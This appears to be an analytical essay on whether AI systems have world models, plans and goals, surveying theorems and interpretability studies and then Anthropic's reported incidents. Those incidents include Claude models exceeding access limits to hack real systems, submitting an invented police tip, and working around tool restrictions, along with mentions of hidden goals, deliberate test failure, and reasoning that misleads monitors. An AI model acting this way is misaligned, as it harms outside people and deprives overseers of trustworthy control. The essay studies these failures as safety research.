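Every competent pilot knows how an aircraft responds to its controls. A flight simulator contains the same information but has no goal of its own. It models the effects of actions without wanting any particular outcome, just as Othello-GPT represents the state of the board without having a goal.

The theorem proves that an agent that is good at achieving goals has a world model, but it does not prove that a system with a world model has goals. The researchers also supply every goal, so the procedure does not test what the agent would do without one.

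Richens and colleagues relate their result to two familiar problems. Planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure recovers a world model from a policy and a goal. Each of the three problems requires two of these to find the third, so a world model alone doesn't determine a system's goal or what it will do.

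The conference poster, *General agents need world models*, sums up the result as "Agents = World models", which invites readers to conclude that every world model is an agent. The theorem on the same poster shows only that capable agents must contain world models. The paper also mentions proposals to avoid agents by building passive oracles, which it describes as "essentially world models". Those proposals would make no sense if every world model were an agent. The paper quotes a similar line from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that an agent does not have a model of its world but is one. Even taken literally, this means only that every agent is a model.

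People also slip into the language of goals when they describe world models. Nanda wrote that Othello-GPT cares only about playing legal moves, and a reader objected that training a network on a task doesn't guarantee that its internal goals match the task. Nanda replied that the claim seemed safe for such a small network, but that "care" was not well defined here. His claim rested on how the network was trained rather than on its internal model of the board, so it didn't depend on the reversed theorem.

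The more careful arguments for catastrophe don't need the converse either, that a system containing a world model must be an agent. Carlsmith treats conflicting goals as a separate premise. Tegmark cited the map inside Llama-2 as evidence that language models are not stochastic parrots, but not as evidence that they have goals. Anyone who treats the map itself as a sign of an agent does need the converse, which the theorem does not prove.

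| Inference | Does the theorem support it? |
| --- | --- |
| It can achieve many multi-step goals, so it has a world model | Yes |
| It has no world model, so it cannot achieve many multi-step goals | Yes, for the same environment |
| It has a world model, so it has goals | No |
| It is excellent at one goal, so it has a complete world model | No |

The second inference helps people who dismiss the risk. If an AI system has no accurate model of some environment, it can't be a general agent there. But failing to find a model with probes doesn't prove that the system lacks one. And a system that is not a general agent may still be dangerous, for example if it is very good at hacking and little else.

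A weaker version of the converse is true. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, point out that an agent with a perfect world model and enough computing power could perform perfectly by looking up the outcome of each action and choosing the best action. Choosing the best action requires a goal, which the world model does not supply. Finding a world model inside a network is therefore a reason to ask what somebody could build with it, as with Bengio's predictor, but it is not evidence that the network is already pursuing a goal.

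### Agents with a single goal

An agent rewarded only for winning doesn't need to keep track of details that don't affect its reward. In an online discussion of Othello-GPT, one commenter illustrated this with a version of Othello that has a "win" button. The agent would learn to press the button on the first move and would never learn the rest of the game. The commenter thought this explained why the copy of Othello-GPT trained on championship games had a poorer world model. That explanation is doubtful, since the copy learned to imitate experts, not to win, and was trained on far fewer games.

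Harwood and colleagues calculate how much an observer who knows nothing about an environment would learn from seeing the best policy for a single reward. With *N* states and *M* actions, the observer would learn exactly *N* log₂ *M* bits, because in almost every environment each state has one best action, and identifying it among *M* possibilities takes log₂ *M* bits. For the environment in the DeepMind experiment, this is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, which is less than six characters of computer text. Fully describing that environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities.

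Othello with a button is one of the exceptions, because the agent's choices in positions that never arise can't affect its reward, so the agent needs to know even less.

None of this contradicts the theorem. The policy for each additional reward can add at most another 46 bits, so an agent that handles only a few rewards can succeed with a very incomplete world model. The agents in the theorem must handle a large set of goals, including some that test each probability directly.

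Richens and colleagues also prove that agents need no world model if they only pursue goals they must reach at the next step. A robot that has to be in the kitchen at the next step needs to know that turning left is its best option, but not whether this works nine times in ten or one time in ten. An observer therefore can't use its choices to put limits on any individual probability. The observer can still learn something from them about which action is better, which is the kind of information that Harwood and colleagues measure.

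A real system may keep less of its world model the longer developers train it on a single task. The commenter who proposed the button expected a large language model placed in a robot to retain most of its general knowledge, because it has plenty of capacity and developers would stop training before it lost much. A smaller, faster copy made for that one job might lose far more. Researchers inspecting the small copy could fail to find knowledge that the large model had, even though the two behaved alike on the job.

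### How demanding are the goals?

Several papers from 2026 extend the theorem and show how much it depends on the choice of goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves versions for agents that choose partly at random and for agents that cannot see the full state of the environment, if the failure rate is below one half. He also shows that simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough to prove the theorem for an agent with a fixed policy in a fully visible environment.

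The second extension is surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the best way to pursue the goals in that proof is to move almost entirely at random. In the example of the stiff door, a robot that wandered about pressing buttons would eventually push the door ten times, and the goal does not penalise it for being slow. Its only real decision is whether to beep or flash. Cifuentes suspects that the result could fail if speed mattered.

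This makes the original theorem less impressive than its title suggests. The goals in the proof are close to bets on the probabilities, and an agent that always bets well must know the odds almost by definition. A robot could be superb at ordinary deliveries but poor at such bets, and the theorem would not apply to it. Harwood and colleagues also find this class of goals unnatural, which is one reason they studied ordinary rewards. Richens and colleagues reply in part that their proof needs only a small set of these goals, and they think other sets of simple tasks would probably work too.

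In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent could meet the theorem's standard at every depth. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions from the current state alone, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some deep enough goal on which it does worse. A single weak spot, even one the agent rarely encounters, can therefore ruin a guarantee that covers everything. For an agent that shops online, the pages for logging in and submitting the order may matter far more than most others on the site. They write that agents often succeed despite a completely wrong model of things irrelevant to the task.

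Their alternative is to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For a failure rate below 0.5 on goals that isolate the transition in question, the error in the estimated probability *P̂* is at most

(1/(2(*n* + 1))) · 1/(1 − 2δ) + (δ/(1 − 2δ)) · *P*(1 − *P*).

With a perfect agent, a probability of 30% and *n* = 10, this gives 4.5 percentage points. However, the certification step compares the agent's choices with the known probability, so it suits auditing an agent in a familiar environment better than learning about an unfamiliar one.

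*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) also finds that agents must encode a partial predictive model if they can bring about the kinds of outcomes useful across many tasks. Such a model need not include anything about power or overseers unless the tasks involve them.

### What the theorem could mean for safety

Richens and colleagues present the theorem as good news for safety. Several safety proposals, including some of Bengio's, require an accurate model of the world to check an agent's plans before it acts. But companies may well build capable agents for environments that nobody knows how to model. The theorem suggests that developers could extract the missing model from the agent itself. This model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long-term goals. Problems such as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in how its developers measure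 success, also become more serious as agents get better at such goals.

This method is far from practical. The test environment had 2,000 combinations of state, action and result to ask about. An environment with a million states and the same five actions would have five trillion, and somebody would first have to list the states. Richens and colleagues call for algorithms that scale better.

A harder problem is that the procedure assumes the agent tries its best at the goals it receives. The theorem would not apply to an agent that recognised the test and deliberately chose badly, and the model extracted from that agent could mislead overseers when they most needed an accurate one.

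Less comfortingly, the theorem also suggests that an agent that reliably achieved long-term goals among people would have to know how they respond to its actions, including its attempts to get around them. Carlsmith's premise about awareness would then largely follow from general capability, and developers could not make an agent safe by keeping it ignorant. The proof does not cover real societies, however, because they change and are only partly visible.

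However, Richens and colleagues also conclude that the difficulty of modelling the real world limits how capable general agents can become, because such agents need world models. Where nobody can learn a domain's dynamics in advance, an agent has to learn them by acting, and it can do so only as fast as the world responds. This is a reason to doubt that an AI system could suddenly master every domain it would need for a takeover. It is less reassuring about domains that people have already described at length in text, such as politics and computer security.

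## Networks in which researchers found plans

An agent that meets the conditions of the DeepMind theorem must contain the information that planning requires, but it need not plan. To find out whether a network plans, researchers use probes and interventions to study the information it contains about its future actions.

Suppose a taxi driver is taking a passenger to hospital. Her position on the map is the present state, and her intention to turn left after the bridge is a plan. If the bridge is closed and she finds another way to the hospital, reaching the hospital is her goal, because she still pursues it after the plan fails. The board representation inside Othello-GPT corresponds only to her position, which doesn't show where she is heading.

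### Pushing boxes in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into the wrong corner, can make the level impossible to solve. This is why researchers often use the game to study planning.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a Sokoban-playing network of a type that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network learned from rewards and had no built-in component for predicting the results of its moves. Yet networks of this type beat MuZero, which plans with an explicit model, and they do better when they get extra time before moving. They might be planning, or they might have learned many useful rules of thumb.

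Bush and colleagues say a system plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. Their network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 grid. The network runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from a square's 32 numbers, the direction from which the player will next step onto the square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The possible values for each are up, down, left, right and never. Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target and the network is about to push it straight there. The correct value for the box's direction is "right" on the box's square and the next two, and "never" on the target. If the network were going to push the box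 along a different route, the correct values would be different even on the same board.

The researchers got the correct answers by letting the network play whole levels and recording what it did. The probes predicted the network's behaviour far better than similar probes that read the board directly. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle itself. When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow.

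The paths grow over successive ticks, several at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Working from both ends can greatly reduce the number of routes to search. With three options at each step, there are 59,049 ten-step routes (3¹⁰), but only 486 five-step half-routes from the two ends combined (2 × 3⁵).

In one example, the network first extends a path along an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it changes which target a box is heading for. The network seems to be evaluating its plans, but this is the least certain part of Bush and colleagues' case, since it rests on individual examples that they call only suggestive.

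The researchers have better evidence that the plans improve with computation. They made the network stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation in each. Over those ticks, the plan that the probes read matched the network's later actions steadily better. During training, the network also began to benefit reliably from extra computation only once its plans had become fairly easy for the probes to read.

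### Making the network carry out another plan

The interventions used levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the network takes the short route. To change the plan for a square, the researchers replaced its 32 numbers, *g*, with

*g′* = *g* + *w*,

where *w* is the set of weights that the probe uses to detect a particular answer. They added the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the network took the long route and still solved the level.

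They did this in 200 levels where the player had two routes and 200 where a box had two routes. The table lists the success rates and, for comparison, those for random weights of similar size.

| Layer changed | Player's route | Random weights | Box's route | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

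Random weights sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between sets. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can make the network avoid it. But the probe's weights worked much more often, especially in the third layer.

The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest, and it still got the boxes onto the targets. It reached the same outcome with a different plan, which is some evidence of a goal, at least within Sokoban. The network also formed plans in levels unlike those it was trained on, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or disappeared.

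The researchers read out the plan and its expected effects on the boxes, but they did not isolate an action model like the one in LeCun's explicit planner. Bush and colleagues also report planning in a network with a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Looking ahead in chess

In an earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found something similar in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural-network chess engine. The full engine combines a network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. They removed the search program and studied the network alone, which receives one position and immediately rates every move.

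The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, since these were likely to require looking ahead. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead to the checkmate, its choice should depend on information about h4.

To test this, the researchers replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this to the square where the third move would land, the log-odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square changed in the altered position, averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. A simple probe could read the best third move from the activations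 with 92% accuracy.

These figures apply to puzzles selected to reveal look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, but that this depends heavily on the position.

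*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. Someone who found the right plan inside the network could therefore still predict the wrong move.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes before it reaches the end of a line. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end, and had set out to show that it did not plan ahead.

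Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added activity representing "green", Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

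When researchers added a planned word, Claude ended the line with it 70% of the time in a sample of 25 poems. They found planned words in only about half the poems they studied, although their method may have missed some. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it, so Claude was writing towards it.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* presented the result as a challenge to the view that language models are just sophisticated autocomplete. That is fair if "autocomplete" means choosing each word without regard to later ones. But this kind of planning doesn't require an especially advanced system. *What’s the plan?* (2026) used simpler methods to change planned rhymes and answers in many language models, including some with only about a billion parameters.

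The rhyme experiment is weaker evidence of a goal than the Sokoban experiment. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude found another rhyme, so it still aimed to rhyme without its first plan. When they added "green", Claude followed the new plan and lost the rhyme, whereas the Sokoban network took the new route and still solved the level. Claude may have lost the rhyme because the added activity was strong enough to override everything else.

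### Measuring whether a system pursues a goal

A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't able to or because it doesn't try. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities towards a goal. The researchers test a model on parts of a task to find out what it can do, then check whether it does as well on the whole task as those abilities allow. For example, if a model can take and average repeated measurements but stops after one when it needs an accurate length, it lacks goal-directedness rather than ability.

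Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in small mazes. They showed the model the whole maze as text and told it to reach a particular square, one step at a time. They then measured the share of its steps that a perfect player might have taken. This share fell in larger mazes and those with more walls, probably because they were harder. But it did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored a maze or swapped the start with the destination. The model therefore kept heading for the right square when its surroundings changed but the difficulty did not.

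They then added a locked door and a key. The model got the key, opened the door and reached the destination every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards the key. In a third maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

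The model may have collected keys in these runs because doing so was one of its goals, or because it had learned from its training text that keys in mazes are usually worth having. Behaviour in a single maze can't distinguish between the two, which is one reason Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's activations. Their probes recovered a rough map of the maze and plans several steps long. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the activations contained more of the longer plan, and afterwards they were more focused on the next step.

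The table compares what researchers found in each network.

| Network | Present state | Future actions | Goal that survives change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Othello-GPT | Yes | Little sign | No |
| Sokoban network | Not in question, since it receives the board | Yes | Some evidence, within Sokoban |
| Leela Chess Zero | Not in question, since it receives the board | Yes, in some positions | Not tested |
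| Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing rhymes | Not tested | Yes, in about half the poems | Weak evidence |
| GPT-OSS-20B, in mazes | Yes, roughly | Yes | Some evidence, for a goal in its instructions |

A goal that came from the instructions may disappear with them. The clearest case of a more lasting goal is one that Anthropic researchers created on purpose. They trained a variant of Claude to please the automated judges used in training, including by catering to their biases. The variant was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but researchers found internal activity that matched it. This suggests that internal evidence can expose a hidden goal, at least when researchers already know there is one to find. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such goals.

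### Do language models have desires?

Philosophers make a similar distinction between representing the world and being disposed to act on it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that the models' activations satisfy the main philosophical theories of representation. For example, the activations carry information about the world, affect what the models write, and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. Their evidence includes Othello-GPT and the map inside Llama-2.

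They are much less sure that language models have stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires. Their main worry is that a slight change in a question's wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to say that a model is pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Alternatively, a single desire, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour.

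The version Goldstein and Levinstein published in 2026 adds a discussion of coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test programs, and try again when something fails. It seems natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to fix it. But its goals come from the user, it doesn't remember earlier sessions, and its behaviour reflects several layers of training and instructions that may conflict. They still consider the question open.

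They expect internal evidence to help settle it, because researchers can inspect a language model completely. Friedman and Duede (2026) reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that even perfect access may not be enough. A defence lawyer may treat a client's innocence as true in court without believing it. A probe that detects what a system treats as true could give the same reading for belief and for this kind of acceptance. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation and the stakes and see what the system does.

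Friedman and Duede apply this to Claude's rhymes. The philosopher Iwan Williams had argued that the planned words are only partly like intentions, because an intention involves commitment, and a rhyme that Claude doesn't choose can still influence the line. Friedman and Duede answer that people also keep a backup plan in mind and leave room for it. Whether Claude does something comparable depends on how it behaves across many situations, not just on what researchers find at one line break.

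Their objection is a good reason not to rely on probes alone. It has less force against the Sokoban study, which measured how its interventions changed the network's play over entire levels. Behaviour alone isn't sufficient either, because a system that conceals a goal may behave just like one that doesn't have it.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that unstable behaviour is not a decisive reason to deny that language models have minds. It also argues that our everyday habit of attributing beliefs and desires to the models is some evidence that they have them, though other evidence could outweigh it.

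### From rhymes and boxes to catastrophe

Planning is one of Carlsmith's premises, and the Sokoban network probably satisfies it within its small world. Nobody designed the network to plan, so developers can't assume that an agent trained by reward is unable to plan just because they never built a planner into it.

The network's plans concern only boxes and walls, however, so it doesn't meet Carlsmith's premise about awareness, and neither does AlphaGo. Claude learned from text about far more, but the plan researchers found in it was for a word at the end of a line. Choosing "rabbit" several words in advance is little evidence that a model could plan a takeover. Coding agents are more relevant because they pursue plans over many steps and can use tools that affect the outside world.

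For such agents, the debate about desires matters less than it might seem. One that pursued a user's goal for only one session could still do serious harm if the session were long enough and the agent had enough access. Unstable goals would be more of an obstacle to a takeover that required agents to pursue the same end across many sessions for months.

The methods in these studies may also help overseers inspect an agent's plans before it acts. Reading the plan an agent writes down is not always enough. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes invents plausible steps that don't match its internal calculations. But Bush and colleagues could read the Sokoban network's plans because they correctly guessed that it would represent the next push from each square. Nobody has a similar list of what to look for in an agent that is planning to deceive its overseers.

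## Unintended actions by Claude on real websites, read two ways

When an AI agent misbehaves outside a laboratory, investigators usually have to work out afterwards what it knew and what it was trying to do. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended, both in tests and in its own internal work. The models could have acted this way because they had a poor picture of the world or because they pursued a task too far.

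### What Claude did

Anthropic sorted the cases into four categories: Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacks it had disclosed in July and September. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

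Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

The case that drew the most attention doesn't fit that description well. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing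 someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that Anthropic found out on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 8 October. Fortune reports that it told them on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They said their own safeguards had limited the impact, but that it was no less serious for an AI system to present invented information as coming from someone who knew about a murder.

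According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026), the Trump administration responded to the report by warning AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

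### Misreading the world or pursuing a task past a limit

Perhaps the models misread the world, and did not understand that the sites were real or what their actions would do to the people who ran them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's earlier hacks to a test environment that accidentally misled the model. Anthropic gave much the same explanation in July. It also fits LeCun's warning about agents that cannot predict the results of their actions, and Marcus's complaint that AI systems lose track of what is happening.

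The other reading is that the models understood enough but kept pursuing the task past a limit that should have stopped them. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the earlier hacks partly to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Such a failure does not require a hidden goal. The dam system floods 40 homes to save electricity because its objective gives the homes no weight.

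These commentators were discussing the earlier hacks, so applying the misreading explanation to the October cases is an inference. Calling those cases "persistence" doesn't rule out a misreading, because the term describes Claude's behavior without indicating what it knew. An agent asked to pay may know that the website is real but still treat the demand as a technical fault, like a broken link.

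The false tip is the October case where misreading seems most plausible. Whether a tip is "destructive" depends on what happens after somebody sends it. To apply that instruction correctly, Claude would have had to foresee that a detective might spend days looking for a person who did not exist. That takes an action model that covers police work, and the tip does not show whether Claude foresaw this. But Claude did not need to predict anything to know that it had never been near the street, so a firm disposition not to lie would have prevented the tip either way.

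### What the models knew

Three kinds of evidence would help distinguish between the explanations: whether a model's reasoning shows that it knew a site was real, whether it stops when told to, and whether the behaviour recurs in other settings. The best evidence of the first two kinds comes from the earlier and more serious hacks, which Anthropic examined in an assessment published on 9 September.

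That assessment covers four incidents across seven test runs. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. In each run, Claude had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most severe case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database.

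The table shows Anthropic's findings for the three models it studied in depth. Researchers restarted each model partway through its run and changed the evidence it saw, to test how it responded to better information.

| Model | Stated view of its target | Response to changed evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Part of a copy of the entire internet, until it realised its mistake | Not the main test; it stopped in the original run but kept attacking in most reruns |
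| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that the exercise allowed it to attack | Attacked much less often after hints that nobody had authorised it |

Opus 4.7 is a clear counterexample to the claim that the models simply failed to recognise that their targets were real. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one, and hardly ever questioned that assumption. It still misunderstood what it had permission to do.

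The internal research model fits the misreading explanation better. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it wasn't, and stopped as soon as it discovered the mistake. But the reruns suggest that this was partly luck.

Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It repeatedly said that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this at face value. In September the company withdrew that claim, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from its statements about them. Researchers had shown fresh copies of the model the individual results it received during the hack, without the rest of the run, and these copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Mythos 5 therefore had the knowledge to interpret those signs but did not apply it during the task.

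Some of this difference is reasonable, because the fresh copies had not read the instruction saying there was no internet access. A model that had read it should have needed more evidence to conclude that the internet was real. But the evidence accumulated over a long run, and the model kept explaining it away. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing.

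If that is right, the two explanations are compatible in this case. The model misread its situation, but its pursuit of the task helped cause the misreading. A better picture of the world might not have prevented this, since the model already recognised real systems when no task depended on their being fake.

Mythos 5 may also not have believed what it said. It was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic's analysis of its activations weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Mythos 5 may have been like the lawyer in Friedman and Duede's example, who treats a client's innocence as true in court without believing it. A reliable probe for whether the model represented its target as real would help a great deal, but the evidence from inside the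 network is not yet that strong.

### Whether the models stopped when told

An agent that is merely mistaken should become more careful as it learns that its target may be real. Suppose that failing the exercise costs 1 unit, harming a real company costs *H* units, and the agent thinks there is a probability *p* that the target is real. Continuing makes sense only if

*p* × *H* < 1.

If harming a company is 100 times as bad as failing an exercise, the agent should stop once the probability that continuing would harm a company exceeds 1%. An agent that continues at 50% is treating the harm as less than twice as bad as failing.

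Language models may not make this kind of calculation, but it shows why uncertainty is a poor excuse. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its behaviour did not change meaningfully. In the original run, when it found signs that the internet was real, it sometimes remarked that its next step would succeed either way, which was true but relevant only to finishing the task. Both findings favour the view that the model gave too little weight to harm.

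The results for Opus 4.7 support the opposite reading, because hints about authorisation greatly changed its behaviour. Its main fault seems to have been failing to ask whether it had permission. A developer could reduce that fault by stating clearly which systems are off limits. None of the original instructions did this.

The instructions in the October cases provide a rough version of the same test. Haiku 4.5 had no rule against submitting forms, so the false tip isn't evidence that it would have ignored one. Fortune mentions another case in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. That looks more like going past a limit, but it isn't clear from this case whether the model expected anyone to receive the forms.

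### Whether the behaviour recurred

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In 9 of 43 runs, the Claude model Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Here, the institute had enabled internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured connection can't explain these actions. However, the exercise was set in a simulated network, and the model could still have mistaken outsiders for part of it.

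Anthropic also built simulated versions of its own incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. They may simply have been right, since it was, and Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

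In September the company considered the misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases make that less certain, because they include milder forms of working around restrictions during internal use. The pattern now covers several models and kinds of task, which suggests a general tendency to persist. But the pattern could also arise if models that go through many simulated exercises in training acquire a general habit of assuming that nothing they touch is real.

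Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but adding more training environments aimed at good conduct reduced it in a separate test. This suggests that the problem came at least partly from the model's disposition, though such training might also make models better at judging their situation.

A failure need not fit either of the two explanations. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a January 2026 paper featured on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, examines whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. The hacks were not nonsensical in this sense, because Anthropic found that the models stuck to the exercises they had been given. It found no goals beyond those exercises, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. The false tip is closer to a nonsensical action, because it is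 hard to see what it could have achieved beyond completing an invented example task.

### The part played by access

The models in the July incidents could reach outside systems because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic believes the hacks would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The models also ran without the anti-hacking safeguards included in Anthropic's released products.

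Most of the harm required both access and a model that kept going when it met a restriction or a sign that something was wrong. The false tip required less, since the form was open to anyone and no instruction forbade using it. In Carlsmith's terms, these cases are mainly evidence about affordances and failed correction, and some are also evidence about goals that conflict with what people want. They are weak evidence about awareness in his sense, because a model can fill in a form or attack a company it has mistaken for a target without understanding how power works.

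Correction failed partly because people were slow. Most of the delay that angered the Philadelphia police came before Anthropic knew about the tip. But a model's account of its situation can also mislead the systems that monitor it. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 hack because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

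Cutting off live internet access prevents this kind of harm whether a model misunderstands the world or understands it and acts anyway. We therefore can't infer from the measure's success which explanation was right, or how accurately Claude understood those websites. The difference matters again once developers restore access, because a model that didn't know a site was real needs clearer information about where it is and what it may do. If the model knew and acted anyway, it needs different training, and better information might only make it more effective.

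## When one finding can reasonably support opposite conclusions

Anthropic's incidents allow two readings partly because nobody knows exactly what the models knew. But people can also agree on every detail of a finding and still draw opposite conclusions from it. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives an example. Alice and Bob come across a chess game that Smith and Jones have left unfinished, and they agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is stronger. Both reason correctly from what they believe, although one of them is wrong about the colours.

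Similarly, two people may accept the same probe result about a world model but disagree about which part of the argument for catastrophic risk it affects.

### Counting possible futures

A result is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Suppose researchers are about to test whether a new language model represents the state of companies and governments in detail, in a form that overseers could read with a probe. Two readers want to know what the result would mean for risk, which both define as the chance that capable AI arrives multiplied by the chance that its goals conflict with ours if it does.

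Real arguments have more steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of catastrophe into four components, with values set to match the estimates of well-known researchers, which range from 0% for LeCun through about 50% for Hinton to almost 100% for computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The component values are rough guesses. Two of the components are enough to show how one finding can raise or lower the estimated risk.

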